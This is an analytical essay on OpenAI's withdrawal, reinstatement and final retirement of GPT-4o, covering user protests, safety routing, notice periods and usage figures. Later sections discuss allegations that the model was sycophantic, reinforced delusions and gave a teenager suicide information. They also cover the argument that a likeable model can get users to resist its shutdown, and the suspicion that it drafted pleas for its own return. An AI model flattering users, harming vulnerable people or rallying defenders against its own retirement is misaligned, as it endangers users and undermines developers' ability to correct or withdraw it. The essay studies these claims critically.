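Several other changes addressed complaints about GPT-5 itself. OpenAI doubled the GPT-5 message limit for Plus subscribers. It also set a limit of 3,000 messages a week for GPT-5 Thinking, after which a smaller reasoning model took over. Altman promised to show which model was answering, which addressed the suspicion that the router was secretly switching people to a cheaper one. He said OpenAI would make it easier to request more thinking manually, and agreed that it should offer something to heavy users who needed more than the $20 plan but less than the $200 plan.

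These concessions made the menu complicated again. From 12 August, paying users could choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" for GPT-5, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models*. With GPT-4o and the additional models they could switch on, Plus subscribers had at least seven options, five days after OpenAI had retired a list of eight. Altman still recommended "Auto" for most people and said that many users loved the automatic switching. The router continued to select a model for anyone who left the menu alone, so OpenAI kept most of what it had wanted from the change.

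OpenAI also began making GPT-5 friendlier within a week of launching it as a less effusive model, because customers missed GPT-4o. Altman was promising a warmer tone by Monday 11 August, and on Thursday 14 August OpenAI released an update meant to restore some of GPT-4o's warmth, about an hour before he and other executives had dinner with a group of reporters in San Francisco. If the update reached every account, it was the only concession on tone that free users received. Altman said that in the longer run people should be able to set ChatGPT's style themselves, whether they wanted more warmth, no emoji or "cold logic".

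### What Altman said about attachment

In a post on X dated 11 August, Altman wrote that some ChatGPT users' attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier kinds of technology. He added that "suddenly deprecating old models that users depended on in their workflows was a mistake". Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, reproduced the post and remarked that the world had been promised AGI, or human-level AI, and had got "gpt-4o withdrawal".

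Altman's apology was narrower than many reports made it sound. He regretted removing the old models so suddenly when people depended on them for their work. He did not say that removing GPT-4o was wrong in itself, or that OpenAI owed anything to people who loved it. He wrote about emotional attachment mainly as a cause for concern. His post added that people had used technology, including AI, in self-destructive ways. TechRadar's *Sam Altman is 'uneasy' about the way people use ChatGPT* took its headline from his discomfort with how much some people relied on the chatbot.

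He also wrote that OpenAI had been "closely tracking" such attachment for about a year. But at the dinner, according to Platformer, he told reporters that the company had assumed nearly everyone would be happy with an upgrade and had not considered the "parasocial" relationships, or one-sided emotional bonds, that some users had formed with GPT-4o. The two statements are hard to reconcile. Perhaps OpenAI's researchers were studying attachment while the launch planners gave it no thought. Or OpenAI may have known about the bonds but misjudged how many people had them, or how loudly they would object.

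At the dinner, Altman described people in such relationships as "a very small percentage" of users. He gave no figure, but even one in a thousand ChatGPT users would have been 700,000 people a week. Asked whether he had felt any grief himself at losing GPT-4o, he said he had "not an ounce of that". But he acknowledged that OpenAI had "totally screwed up some things on the rollout" (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*), and said it had learned a lesson about changing a product overnight when so many people use it.

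## The February 2026 retirement and what followed

GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for another six months after OpenAI restored it for paying users. During that time, the company routed some conversations away from the model but kept it in the menu. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model.

### On the menu, but not answering everything

On 2 September 2025, three weeks after GPT-4o returned to the model picker, OpenAI said it would start sending sensitive conversations to reasoning models. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) presented the change alongside parental controls, as part of 120 days of work on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. The announcement drew much less anger than the system itself did once people saw it at work.

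In the last week of September, subscribers who had selected GPT-4o noticed that some replies did not sound like it. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, by the pseudonymous lex-au, describes an investigation posted on X on 27 September, which found that an undocumented model called "gpt-5-chat-safety" was answering messages meant for other models. This is one user's unreviewed analysis, but OpenAI confirmed the main point that weekend. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that the company was testing a "safety routing system" (27 September by most accounts, 28 September by others). In the statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, Turley said that the system worked message by message, that each switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked.

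Turley also said that routing applied to "sensitive and emotional topics". As The Decoder pointed out, this was broader than OpenAI's first description of routing as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress". Those topics could make up most of a conversation for someone who used GPT-4o as a confidant. ChatGPT named the active model only when asked, so a subscriber could read several replies from another model and believe that GPT-4o had written them. Altman had promised in August to show users which model was answering.

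Many experts and users welcomed the new safeguards, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT*, while others accused OpenAI of treating adults like children. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) claims that the router reacted to any personal language, or to any message that addressed the model as a character, whether or not the user was in distress. It cites an "independent technical analysis" without naming it, so there is no good public evidence of how often the router stepped in needlessly. The release also reports a survey of 604 people, in which 79% of those who used GPT-4o as an accessibility aid said that routing made it harder or impossible to use. Because the campaign ran the survey itself, the results show how committed users felt about routing but not how many subscribers it affected.

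On 3 October, OpenAI changed the system to send sensitive messages from people who had picked a non-reasoning model, such as GPT-4o, to GPT-5 Instant, the fast version of GPT-5. According to its release notes, the company had trained GPT-5 Instant to respond to distress as well as the slower reasoning model did. Replies became quicker but still came from a model the user had not chosen.

According to the #keep4o movement, Altman conceded in mid-October that the restrictions had been too tight. The movement also reports that, in a livestream later that month, he said OpenAI had "no plans to sunset 4o" and answered "Yes" when a user asked whether adults would get legacy models back without rerouting. The movement is a partisan source, and its timeline differs from OpenAI's records on some other dates. If the quotes are accurate, "no plans" was not a promise to keep the model, but a subscriber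 deciding whether to renew could reasonably have been reassured by both answers.

### Fifteen days' notice

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, together with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini. It had already announced the retirement of the Instant and Thinking versions of GPT-5, the model it had launched to replace GPT-4o. They left the app on the same day as GPT-4o.

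OpenAI said it chose the timing because its newer models now offered what people had missed in August and because hardly anyone still chose GPT-4o. It had used feedback from those users in developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and users could choose a "Friendly" style or adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounded. OpenAI added that retiring old models let it concentrate on improving the ones most people used. It did not mention safety, although Small (2026) noted that the company faced several wrongful-death lawsuits that named the model.

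The first reason soon weakened. OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, 26 days after GPT-4o, according to its help page on the retirements. Anyone who had followed the company's advice and settled on GPT-5.1 had to switch models again within a month.

The notice period drew more criticism than the reasons did, because Altman had promised in August 2025 to give "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever retired the model. ITPro's *OpenAI admits 'losing access to GPT‑4o will feel frustrating' for users* and Briefly's *OpenAI axes ChatGPT models with just two weeks' warning* both mentioned the promise when reporting the new date. The Hans India's *OpenAI to Phase Out GPT-4o and Older Models from ChatGPT* (2026), however, said the announcement appeared to honour the promise, since users now had time to adapt.

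Altman never said how long "plenty" was, so nobody can prove that he broke his word. But 15 days is short by OpenAI's own standards. The company gives developers about that much notice when it withdraws a preview model, and it advises them not to build critical work on preview models unless they can switch to another model quickly. Individual subscribers, to whom Altman had made the promise, had the least time. Developers who used the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o through the API had 91 days' warning of its end, and Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using GPT-4o in their Custom GPTs until 3 April, nine weeks after the announcement.

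Some of them may have expected it. When OpenAI told developers in November that it would end the API alias, VentureBeat wrote that the decision raised questions about how long GPT-4o would remain in consumer products. According to the #keep4o movement, a company spokesperson said at the time that OpenAI had no schedule for removing the model from ChatGPT. Ten weeks later, the company had scheduled its removal.

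### What "0.1% of users" counts

OpenAI cited a single figure to support its decision, that "only 0.1% of users" were "still choosing GPT‑4o each day". The figure came from the monitoring that Altman had announced in August.

The 0.1% figure covers people who picked the model on a given day, so someone who used it once a week would count on one day in seven. OpenAI did not specify whether "users" meant everyone who opened ChatGPT that day or the much larger number who opened it in a week, so estimates of how many people were affected differ. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) assumed 100 million daily users and arrived at about 100,000 people. Other press reports reached about 800,000 by taking 0.1% of roughly 800 million weekly users.

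The lower estimate is slightly too low if the weekly total is right. If 800 million people use ChatGPT at least once a week, the seven daily totals must add up to at least 800 million, an average of at least 114 million users a day. The number choosing GPT-4o on a typical day was therefore between about 114,000 and 800,000. More people would have used it over a week or a month.

Most of the people in OpenAI's denominator could not have chosen GPT-4o at all, because free accounts had lost it in August. The #keep4o movement called this "denominator inflation", and its objection is sound. To get the share among people who had the choice, one has to divide 0.1% by the fraction of users who paid:

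- If one user in ten paid, 1% of subscribers chose GPT-4o on a given day.
- If one in twenty paid, 2% did.

OpenAI's announcement did not break usage down by plan, but its revenue suggests a ceiling on the number of subscribers. The company expected its annualised revenue to pass $20 billion by the end of 2025. If all of that had come from Plus subscriptions at $240 a year, there would have been about 83 million subscribers, or roughly one in ten of 800 million weekly users. The real proportion was probably lower, since OpenAI also earned money from business plans and the API. Among subscribers, then, GPT-4o's share was probably above 1%. (This assumes that OpenAI measured against weekly users. If it used daily users, the share among subscribers would be smaller, because people who pay for ChatGPT presumably open it more often than people who don't.)

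Among people who could choose GPT-4o, the share who did was probably at least ten times the published figure, but they were still a small minority. Even if all 800,000 people in the highest estimate had been Plus subscribers and cancelled, OpenAI would have lost only about 1% of its revenue.

The figure may also understate how many people wanted GPT-4o, because it was no longer the default and subscribers had to open a menu to select it. Before August 2025, few Plus subscribers had used that menu to reach the reasoning models they were paying for, and many who would have preferred GPT-4o may likewise have stayed with the default. The campaign also argues that routing drove people away and that OpenAI left faults in GPT-4o unfixed to push them towards newer models. Routing may well have driven people away, since it interfered with the conversations for which some had kept the model. The press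 release offers no evidence of deliberate neglect.

### The second protest

The campaigners had won GPT-4o's return in August 2025 and expected to win again. One Reddit user quoted by TechRadar wrote, "We brought 4o back last time. We'll bring it back again," and proposed another round of petitions. Another subscriber wrote that it was "time to cancel". A third said that people had built long creative projects, study routines and emotional support around GPT-4o, and asked why OpenAI could not at least keep it as an opt-in choice.

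This time users had two weeks to organise before the model disappeared. On Friday 6 February Altman appeared live on TBPN, a technology podcast, and one of the hosts told him that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Altman did not address the retirement directly. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, he said that relationships with chatbots were something "we got to worry about more" and were no longer an abstract concept. Campaigners took this as an insult to people who had benefited from the model.

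Four days later the #keep4o movement issued its press release. The movement demanded that OpenAI restore GPT-4o in ChatGPT, publish the model's weights and apologise. Members would cancel their subscriptions together on the day of the retirement unless the company agreed by the end of 12 February. The movement also asked the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate's banking committee to investigate OpenAI, and warned investors that a company which treated its most devoted customers with contempt had a "terminal liability". The release described users posting videos of themselves in tears and mailing handwritten letters to San Francisco.

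According to Small, more than 21,000 people had signed a Change.org petition by 17 February. Small also mentions a woman who told the BBC that she had wept over the "death" of Barry, her AI husband. Signing a petition takes little effort, and people who never used GPT-4o could sign too. But if most of the signatures came from users, they represent a substantial part of a group that may have numbered little more than 100,000 on an average day.

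When Fortune asked for comment, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the blog post of 29 January. The day before the retirement, The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) predicted that the removal was "likely for good" and that the new warmth settings would probably not satisfy the model's most loyal users. OpenAI removed the model from the picker on 13 February as planned.

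In August 2025, Altman gave way after about a day to users who had had no chance to prepare, whereas two weeks of organised opposition in 2026 changed nothing. But the later protest came from a much narrower group. The August removal affected every free and Plus account, interrupted people's work, and moved them to a successor whose router was broken for part of that day. By February, nearly everyone had been using newer models for six months. The people who still chose GPT-4o cared about it a great deal, but losing them would do OpenAI little harm.

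Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some users tried to preserve the model by setting up their own versions, using the API and training them on GPT-4o's output. How long that could work depended on how long OpenAI left the API open.

### How long GPT-4o lasted outside the picker

OpenAI's announcement on 29 January said that nothing was changing in the API "at this time", which was accurate, but a change was already scheduled. According to OpenAI's list of API retirements, the company had notified developers on 18 November 2025 that chatgpt-4o-latest, the alias for the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, would end on 17 February 2026. (The campaign's release gives 28 November and 16 February.) OpenAI recommended moving to gpt-5.1-chat-latest, the equivalent alias for GPT-5.1, but it shut that alias down too on 23 July 2026, about five months after the first.

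Access through Custom GPTs ended on 3 April. OpenAI states that GPT-4o was "fully retired across all plans" after that date, and Custom GPTs that had used it switched automatically to the closest newer model. A separate OpenAI help page for companies and universities has caused some confusion because it describes GPT-4o as no longer available but also lists it among the legacy models an administrator can enable. The page also mentions GPT-5.5, a later model, so OpenAI must have revised it after the retirement and probably left the old list there by mistake.

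That left the three dated snapshots. On 22 April OpenAI announced that it would shut down the oldest, from May 2024, on 23 October, along with other old models such as GPT-4 and o1. It said it was doing this to improve reliability and help developers choose the right model. Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era* that OpenAI had switched off the old versions of GPT-4 and o1 on 23 October. By 18 November the May snapshot no longer appeared on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns, which fits the plan.

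The same list gives 14 January 2027 as the final shutdown date, as the press had reported. As of December 2026, developers can still call the August and November 2024 snapshots, but OpenAI has marked both as deprecated and they have only weeks left. Neither is the version ChatGPT users knew in the summer of 2025.

Many people who will notice the January shutdown have probably never thought about GPT-4o. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) warns website owners that a chatbot or writing tool installed in 2024 or 2025 may be using GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4o mini without their knowledge. Such tools usually call the model by its general name, "gpt-4o", which does not appear in OpenAI's notice, so the article advises owners to assume that this name will stop working too. OpenAI's recommended replacement, GPT-6 Luna, costs less per token, but it reasons before it answers,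 which can make replies slower, raise the total cost and break older software. Versions that customers have fine-tuned (trained further for their own purposes) will stop working on the same day.

This is a very clear case of instrumental dependence, and the people affected have done little to resist. By mid-November, the complaint on OpenAI's developer forum about the missing notice had about 200 views and no replies. Another post, which asked OpenAI to keep GPT-4.1 until there was a "genuine behavioral replacement", had eight replies (OpenAI's forum index lists both). GPT-4.1 ends on the same day.

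### Notice after GPT-4o

OpenAI has since given ChatGPT's users longer warnings. On 28 May 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from the app after 30 days and o3 after 90. Both models were already hidden behind a setting and open only to paying users. OpenAI said it was retiring them because their usage was limited, much as it had said of GPT-4o.

| Model and where it was available | Notice given | Access ends | Days of notice |
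|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, first removal | None | 7 August 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, retirement | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 |
| GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 |
| o3 in ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 |
| chatgpt-4o-latest in the API | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 |
| GPT-4o snapshots of August and November 2024 in the API | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 |
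| GPT-4o snapshot of May 2024 in the API | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 184 |

OpenAI did not explain why o3 got three times as much notice as GPT-4.5, or connect either notice period to the complaints about GPT-4o, though the complaints probably played some part. The change is an improvement for individual subscribers, since an o3 user had six times as long to prepare as a GPT-4o user had in February. But OpenAI announces each notice period when it announces the retirement, and its published minimum periods apply to the API, so ChatGPT subscribers cannot know in advance how much warning to expect.

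OpenAI has not always kept to its published minimum notice period. It gave three months' notice for the last GPT-4o snapshots instead of the six that would have kept them running until mid-April 2027. Digital Matters points out that OpenAI gave no reason for the shorter period, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was using its exception for safety and compliance. Two weeks before the GPT-4o notice, it had given the full six months for GPT-5.1. In August 2026 the policy also committed OpenAI to giving "as much notice as reasonably possible" whenever that exception applied, but the company had removed that sentence by 18 November.

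## The view that dependence limits a developer's power to withdraw a model

OpenAI had the legal right and the technical means to remove GPT-4o in August 2025, but it reversed its decision about a day later. Those who think dependence limits a developer's power cite this reversal. They argue that once enough people rely on a model, a developer can find the consequences of removing it unacceptable.

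Some take the argument further than others. Platformer's writer expected only that ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users would push OpenAI towards slower, more considered changes. He compared ChatGPT to Google Docs, whose staff had once told him, in effect, that they moved slowly because users hate change. *The GPT-4o Shock*, a small study from August 2025, concludes that attachment to AI could grow faster than the ability to regulate it. Some writers on AI safety add that people who love a model will resist its removal, even if nobody designed it to have that effect.

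### How reliance turns into protest

Dependence begins with the effort people put into one model. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the #keep4o hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. Users described learning GPT-4o's quirks and building prompts and routines around its answers. One person who used it as a partner in a creative business called its sudden loss "a huge blow to business". Others had put the same kind of effort into something closer to a friendship. Much of what these users had built depended on GPT-4o's particular behaviour.

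Users could not take GPT-4o to another company, as they can take a phone number when they switch carriers. Wu draws on the view, from research into data portability, that people who can't take their data with them lose bargaining power when a service changes. ChatGPT users could export their old conversations, but OpenAI kept the model that had generated the replies. The API was only a partial alternative, because other chat apps that used it lacked ChatGPT's memory of the user.

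People's responses to such a loss depend partly on whether they think they can take the companion elsewhere. Lai summarises research by Banks on the closure of Soulmate, an AI companion app. Some users tried to "reincarnate" their companion on another service, while those who thought it could exist only in the app grieved for it as dead.

The economist Albert Hirschman described this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm, organisation or state gets worse, its customers or members can leave ("exit") or stay and try to change it ("voice"). Loyalty makes people slower to leave and more willing to complain. Lai cites later studies of online platforms, which found that collective protest is more likely when a company decides alone and its users have few real ways to be heard and would lose a lot by leaving. All three conditions applied to GPT-4o's most committed users.

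The posts that Wu collected fit this account. Of the 57,419 that were clear enough to classify, 10.9% were mainly about organising the campaign and only 2.3% were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 28% said that nothing else was equivalent. But people who moved to another chatbot had little reason to post under #keep4o, so these figures can't show how many users left and how many stayed to protest.

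Hirschman also argued that complaints carry more weight when the people making them could leave, since a firm can ignore captive customers. OpenAI probably listened to users who felt unable to leave because they were attached to GPT-4o rather than to the company. As long as ChatGPT offered the model, cancelling a subscription meant giving it up. Once OpenAI removed it, these users lost their main reason to stay, and their threats to cancel became more credible. OpenAI then restored GPT-4o for paying users only, which gave them a reason to keep subscribing.

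The developer then has to weigh lost subscriptions, bad press and possible harm to distressed users against what it gains from removal, such as spare computing power and a simpler product. A company that judges the danger by the volume of complaints could badly overestimate how many customers it stands to lose, because one customer can post many times. Lai's 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts. Wu's 61,846 posts came from 6,270 accounts, almost ten each, and had gathered 58 million views.

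### The argument that affection protects a model

In the safety writers' version of the argument, training on users' approval makes a model likeable, and people who like it campaign to keep it, which makes it harder to remove. If developers retire only the models that nobody will fight for, the models still in service will increasingly be ones that attract defenders. A model trying to avoid shutdown would aim for much the same outcome, but the argument doesn't require the model to want anything. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) relays one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which makes the attachment itself a safety concern.

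A sycophantic model might also help the campaign directly. A user who asks GPT-4o whether to fight for its return may get encouragement and a draft letter. In August 2025, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as "roon" wrote that he had received "quite a few DMs" asking for GPT-4o back, many of them "clearly written by 4o". Kellogg reproduced the exchange, in which another user replied that the scary thing was that GPT-4o had not written the messages.

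Neither offered proof. Roon gave no count and seems to have judged by style, which people who talk to a chatbot every day may pick up. Even if GPT-4o did write the messages, users may have asked it to, just as people ask chatbots to write complaints to their landlords. Showing that the model had steered its defenders would require conversations in which it brought up its removal unprompted or urged a hesitant user to act.

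*The Rise of Parasitic AI* looks for influence of that kind. Its author searched hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts to learn what chatbots were doing with users who seemed to have become psychotic. A search for strange cases can establish that they exist, but not how common they are among people who wanted GPT-4o back. The essay opens with an offer to archive AI personas for readers who realise that their relationship with an AI is unhealthy but still care about its persona. The offer suggests that some people wanted to preserve a companion even after deciding that it was bad for them.

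Many protesters had ordinary reasons for wanting GPT-4o. It suited them better than GPT-5, and customers protest when a company discontinues a good product without anyone claiming that the product has protected itself. This is a fair answer to the suggestion that the protesters were dupes, but the claim that affection makes a model harder to remove holds whether users liked the model because it was useful or because it flattered them. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o partly on users' approval, which gives some support to the first step in the argument, though how much that training added to the protest is unknown.

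### What *The GPT-4o Shock* can show

*The GPT-4o Shock* examines 150 Japanese and English posts from several social media and video-sharing services, collected on 8 and 9 August 2025, for signs of attachment and resistance. Users often described GPT-4o as a trusted partner or an "AI boyfriend". The Japanese posts mostly expressed loss, while the English ones contained more anger, memes and commentary on the controversy. A preliminary statistical check found substantially more attachment in the Japanese posts, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

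The author infers from this that when people are strongly attached to a model, even a change made for safety can meet fast, widespread resistance, which leaves less time to correct the model's behaviour. The author warns that attachment could overtake enforcement even earlier if robots that inspire such bonds become common, and proposes gradual transitions, a period in which the old and new models are both available, and measuring attachment before it becomes irreversible.

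The posts show that people in both languages reacted this way within two days. They can't show how common the reaction was, because people with no strong feelings rarely post about a software update. The posts were not a random sample, and even a random sample of 150 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points on a share near one half. The difference between the languages could also come from where the author looked. If more of the Japanese posts came from services where people confide in each other, and more of the English ones from services where they joke, the same gap would appear even if the two groups of users did not differ.

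The sample may also mix posts by people who thought GPT-4o was gone for good with posts by people who had heard it was returning. Altman's promise to bring it back came in the early morning of 9 August, Japan time.

The conclusion about regulation goes well beyond this evidence. The users were reacting to a company's product decision, which OpenAI had not presented as a safety measure. They might accept a withdrawal ordered by a regulator that explained the danger, even if they would not accept one from a company they suspected of cutting costs. They might also resent a regulator more. The 150 posts are a reason to run a better test, which would give randomly chosen groups of users different reasons for the withdrawal of their model (cost, safety or a court order) and compare how many in each group objected.

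### A delay at a price

The study's practical advice has fared better than its forecast. After the reversal, GPT-4o ran alongside its successors for about six months, much as the author recommended, and OpenAI then retired it for good. TechRadar's *'I'm grieving': OpenAI has switched off ChatGPT-4o* reported that a "substantial chunk" of users preferred the model, but OpenAI kept to its decision. On the opposing view, the retirement is more telling than the reversal, because dependence delayed the withdrawal and made it harder but did not prevent it.

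Wu counted only original posts on X that used the #keep4o hashtag, and found that they peaked around the February retirement, at a higher level than in August. OpenAI therefore seems to have held firm against a larger organised campaign than the one it had given in to. But more people were not necessarily upset in February, because in August the hashtag was new and much of the anger was on Reddit.

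The August protest also achieved less than some accounts suggest. Keeman and Keeman write that OpenAI restored GPT-4o "as the default for paying users", but it returned only as a menu option. From September, safety routing also replaced GPT-4o in some emotional conversations. In a statement reproduced by Willison, Turley compared this to the existing practice of sending questions that needed more thought to reasoning models. A developer may still be able to withdraw a model gradually even if it can't do so all at once.

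Comparing the cost of removing a model now with the cost of waiting a month can help explain why the outcomes differed. Suppose removal would cost the company *C* in lost customers and bad publicity today and *C′* in a month, and keeping the model running for that month would cost *G*. Waiting is cheaper if *G* + *C′* is less than *C*. In a made-up example, if removal would cost $60 million today and $45 million next month, and keeping the model costs $5 million a month, the company should wait. Later, when waiting another month would reduce the cost of removal only from $12 million to $10 million, it should remove the model.

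GPT-4o's *C* probably rose for as long as it was the default, because new users kept getting used to it. After August 2025, new users got GPT-5 and some of GPT-4o's existing users stopped using it, so *C* probably fell. OpenAI could therefore have made the same calculation both times and reached opposite answers, even if it was no more willing to upset its customers the second time.

The first view would be right if users' attachment kept growing, because a developer that found the consequences of withdrawing a model too serious now would find them worse a month later. A popular companion model that stayed the default for years could reach that point. GPT-4o did not, partly because OpenAI had stopped making it the default before trying to retire it permanently.

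### What caused the August reversal

This view assumes that the protest caused the reversal. OpenAI said that it did. In a Reddit post quoted by Fortune, Altman wrote "ok, we hear you all on 4o" and thanked users for their feedback "(and the passion!)". The complaints very likely played some part, since he promised to bring the model back in the middle of the outcry. But OpenAI's explanation can't settle the matter, because a company looks better saying it listened to its customers than admitting to a botched launch.

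Altman may have moved so fast because GPT-5's launch had gone wrong that day, and bringing back a familiar model gave unhappy customers something that worked while OpenAI repaired the router. But the fault doesn't explain why OpenAI made GPT-4o more prominent in the menu several days later, or why it kept the model for six months after GPT-5 was working.

A shortage of computing power helps to explain why OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying users, but it can't explain why OpenAI wanted to restore the model, because a shortage is a reason to remove models. OpenAI was still running GPT-4o for developers and for customers on its higher plans, so it only had to extend access. If it had shut the model down completely, reinstatement would have cost more and the same protest might have failed.

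Competition is harder to separate from dependence, because rivals matter to OpenAI only if its customers might switch to them. One user in Lai's collection, referring to Google's chatbot, wrote, "Maybe it's time I get used to Gemini". But fear of rivals alone can't explain why the two protests ended differently. In December 2025 Altman was pressing his staff to get ChatGPT to the top of a public leaderboard, yet two months later OpenAI retired GPT-4o, which far fewer customers were using by then.

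Lai puts more weight on how OpenAI made the change. She scored posts from 0 to 3 by how directly they described a loss of choice, and concluded that this loss had helped turn private grievances into a collective protest about rights. The two ideas partly overlap, since someone who complains that OpenAI took away their choice is close to claiming a right to choose. Lai treats her results as associations rather than proof of cause.

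OpenAI's concessions suggest that users' desire for choice and their attachment to GPT-4o both mattered. The company also restored o3 and GPT-4.1, which are better known for reasoning and coding than for companionship, apparently in response to users who wanted their options back. But it promised GPT-4o's return before that of the others and made it the easiest of them to find.

Concern for distressed users seems to have mattered less. Free accounts must have included many people attached to GPT-4o, and OpenAI left them without it. Either it did not think the loss would seriously harm them, or it gave more weight to the cost of serving them.

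The #keep4o movement alleges that Altman's assurances in October, including that there were no plans to retire GPT-4o, were meant to stop subscribers from leaving over the holiday season. If so, OpenAI was knowingly using people's attachment to protect its revenue. But the campaign inferred this motive from the timing of his remarks, and Altman could have said the same things if OpenAI had not yet decided what to do.

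OpenAI's records could settle most of this. Hourly cancellations on each plan from 7 to 12 August, compared with a normal week, would show how many people had left by the time Altman made his promise. If the number was small, he was reacting to the publicity or to losses he feared. Since he reportedly made the decision himself, his messages between the launch and midday on Friday would be the best evidence. They might also show that OpenAI had planned to restore the model if the launch went badly, in which case the protest led the company to carry out that plan rather than change its mind.

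Other records would show whether the protest kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT until February. It did if OpenAI set an earlier retirement date and postponed it because of the campaign. If OpenAI never set an earlier date, it may simply have been waiting for usage to fall, as Altman had said it would. The company's estimates of what it would cost to restore GPT-4o for free users, together with distressed users' messages to its support staff, would show whether anyone weighed the harm to free users before excluding them.

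## The view that GPT-4o should have been withdrawn sooner

A company that weighs lost subscribers against the cost of running a model can leave out the people the model harms while it stays in service. Some lawyers, researchers and journalists, and at least one OpenAI employee, think this harm mattered most. They think OpenAI was right to remove GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, even if it did so for other reasons, and that Altman was wrong to promise a day later to bring it back.

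### Why the same manner could comfort and harm

The argument is that the qualities users liked in GPT-4o could harm some of them. The model was warm, remembered what people told it and seldom contradicted them. This does little damage to someone drafting a short story, but someone who believes that the neighbours are spying on them needs to hear some doubt, and a model that agrees may strengthen the belief. The user then has a reason to prefer the chatbot to relatives who argue, and hears less from anyone who might disagree.

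Plaintiffs' lawyers set out much of this in a petition that cites recent psychiatric papers. A judge granted the petition in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). The lawyers also say that ChatGPT missed chances to intervene when users began to doubt their own delusions.

Georgetown Law's brief lists cases that the New York Times had reported before GPT-5 came out. ChatGPT encouraged one man to stop taking his anti-anxiety medication and told him he could fly if he believed it hard enough. Another man, diagnosed with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, became romantically involved with the chatbot and died after charging at police with a knife. The brief also quotes Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher, who said that fully addressing sycophancy would require substantial changes to how developers build and train models. If he is right, the April rollback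 could not have made GPT-4o safe.

After the reinstatement, only people who paid for ChatGPT and deliberately chose GPT-4o were using it. If the people most attached to the model were also the most likely to be hurt by it, OpenAI had kept it available to the wrong group. That link is plausible, but people can be attached to a model without being vulnerable, and many of those subscribers may have been well.

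In November 2025, roon, the OpenAI employee who had received pleas apparently written by GPT-4o, posted that the model was insufficiently aligned, meaning it did not reliably behave as it should, and that he hoped it would die soon. When OpenAI retired the model, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Users Launch Movement to Save Most Sycophantic Version of ChatGPT* argued that the company owed nobody continued access but should have kept people from becoming dependent. The article called the model an "engagement trap" but noted that OpenAI denies tuning it for engagement.

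Many users would answer that GPT-4o helped them, and some said it had got them through depression. Harm to a few people does not show that a product does more harm than good overall. The critics can reply that a death outweighs a great deal of comfort, particularly if a safer model could provide most of it.

### What the families allege and how OpenAI answers

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman on 26 August 2025, less than three weeks after Altman promised to restore GPT-4o. Their son Adam, a 16-year-old in California, had died by suicide on 11 April. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (Edelson, Wade-Scott, Scharg and colleagues, 2025) alleges that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to treat it as his closest confidant, and that it gave him information about suicide methods. The complaint quotes a reply in which ChatGPT told him that it had seen his darkest thoughts and was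 "Still your friend". It also alleges that when he wrote that he wanted someone to find evidence of his plans and stop him, ChatGPT urged him to keep the evidence hidden.

The lawyers blame GPT-4o's memory of personal details, humanlike manner, sycophancy, tendency to prolong conversations and constant availability. They argue that OpenAI chose these features to make users psychologically dependent, and that it should have designed the product differently or warned people about it. Jay Edelson, who leads the family's legal team, told Fortune (2025) that the trial would be about whether OpenAI had rushed "a dangerous version of ChatGPT" to market. But retiring GPT-4o removed only some of the features the lawyers object to, since its successors are also available at any hour.

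OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its answer, filed on 25 November 2025, it said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also blamed his "misuse" of the product, because its terms forbid users to ask for advice on self-harm, as Thubron reported in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. Edelson called the response disturbing and said Adam had used ChatGPT exactly as OpenAI had programmed it to act.

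The chat logs that OpenAI submitted are sealed, so the public knows only what each side has chosen to describe. Both descriptions could be accurate. Edelson and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT sometimes mentioned crisis services but say it went on to answer his questions. A hundred suggestions to seek help would not excuse dangerous replies elsewhere in the same conversations, but even the worst replies do not, on their own, establish that they caused his death.

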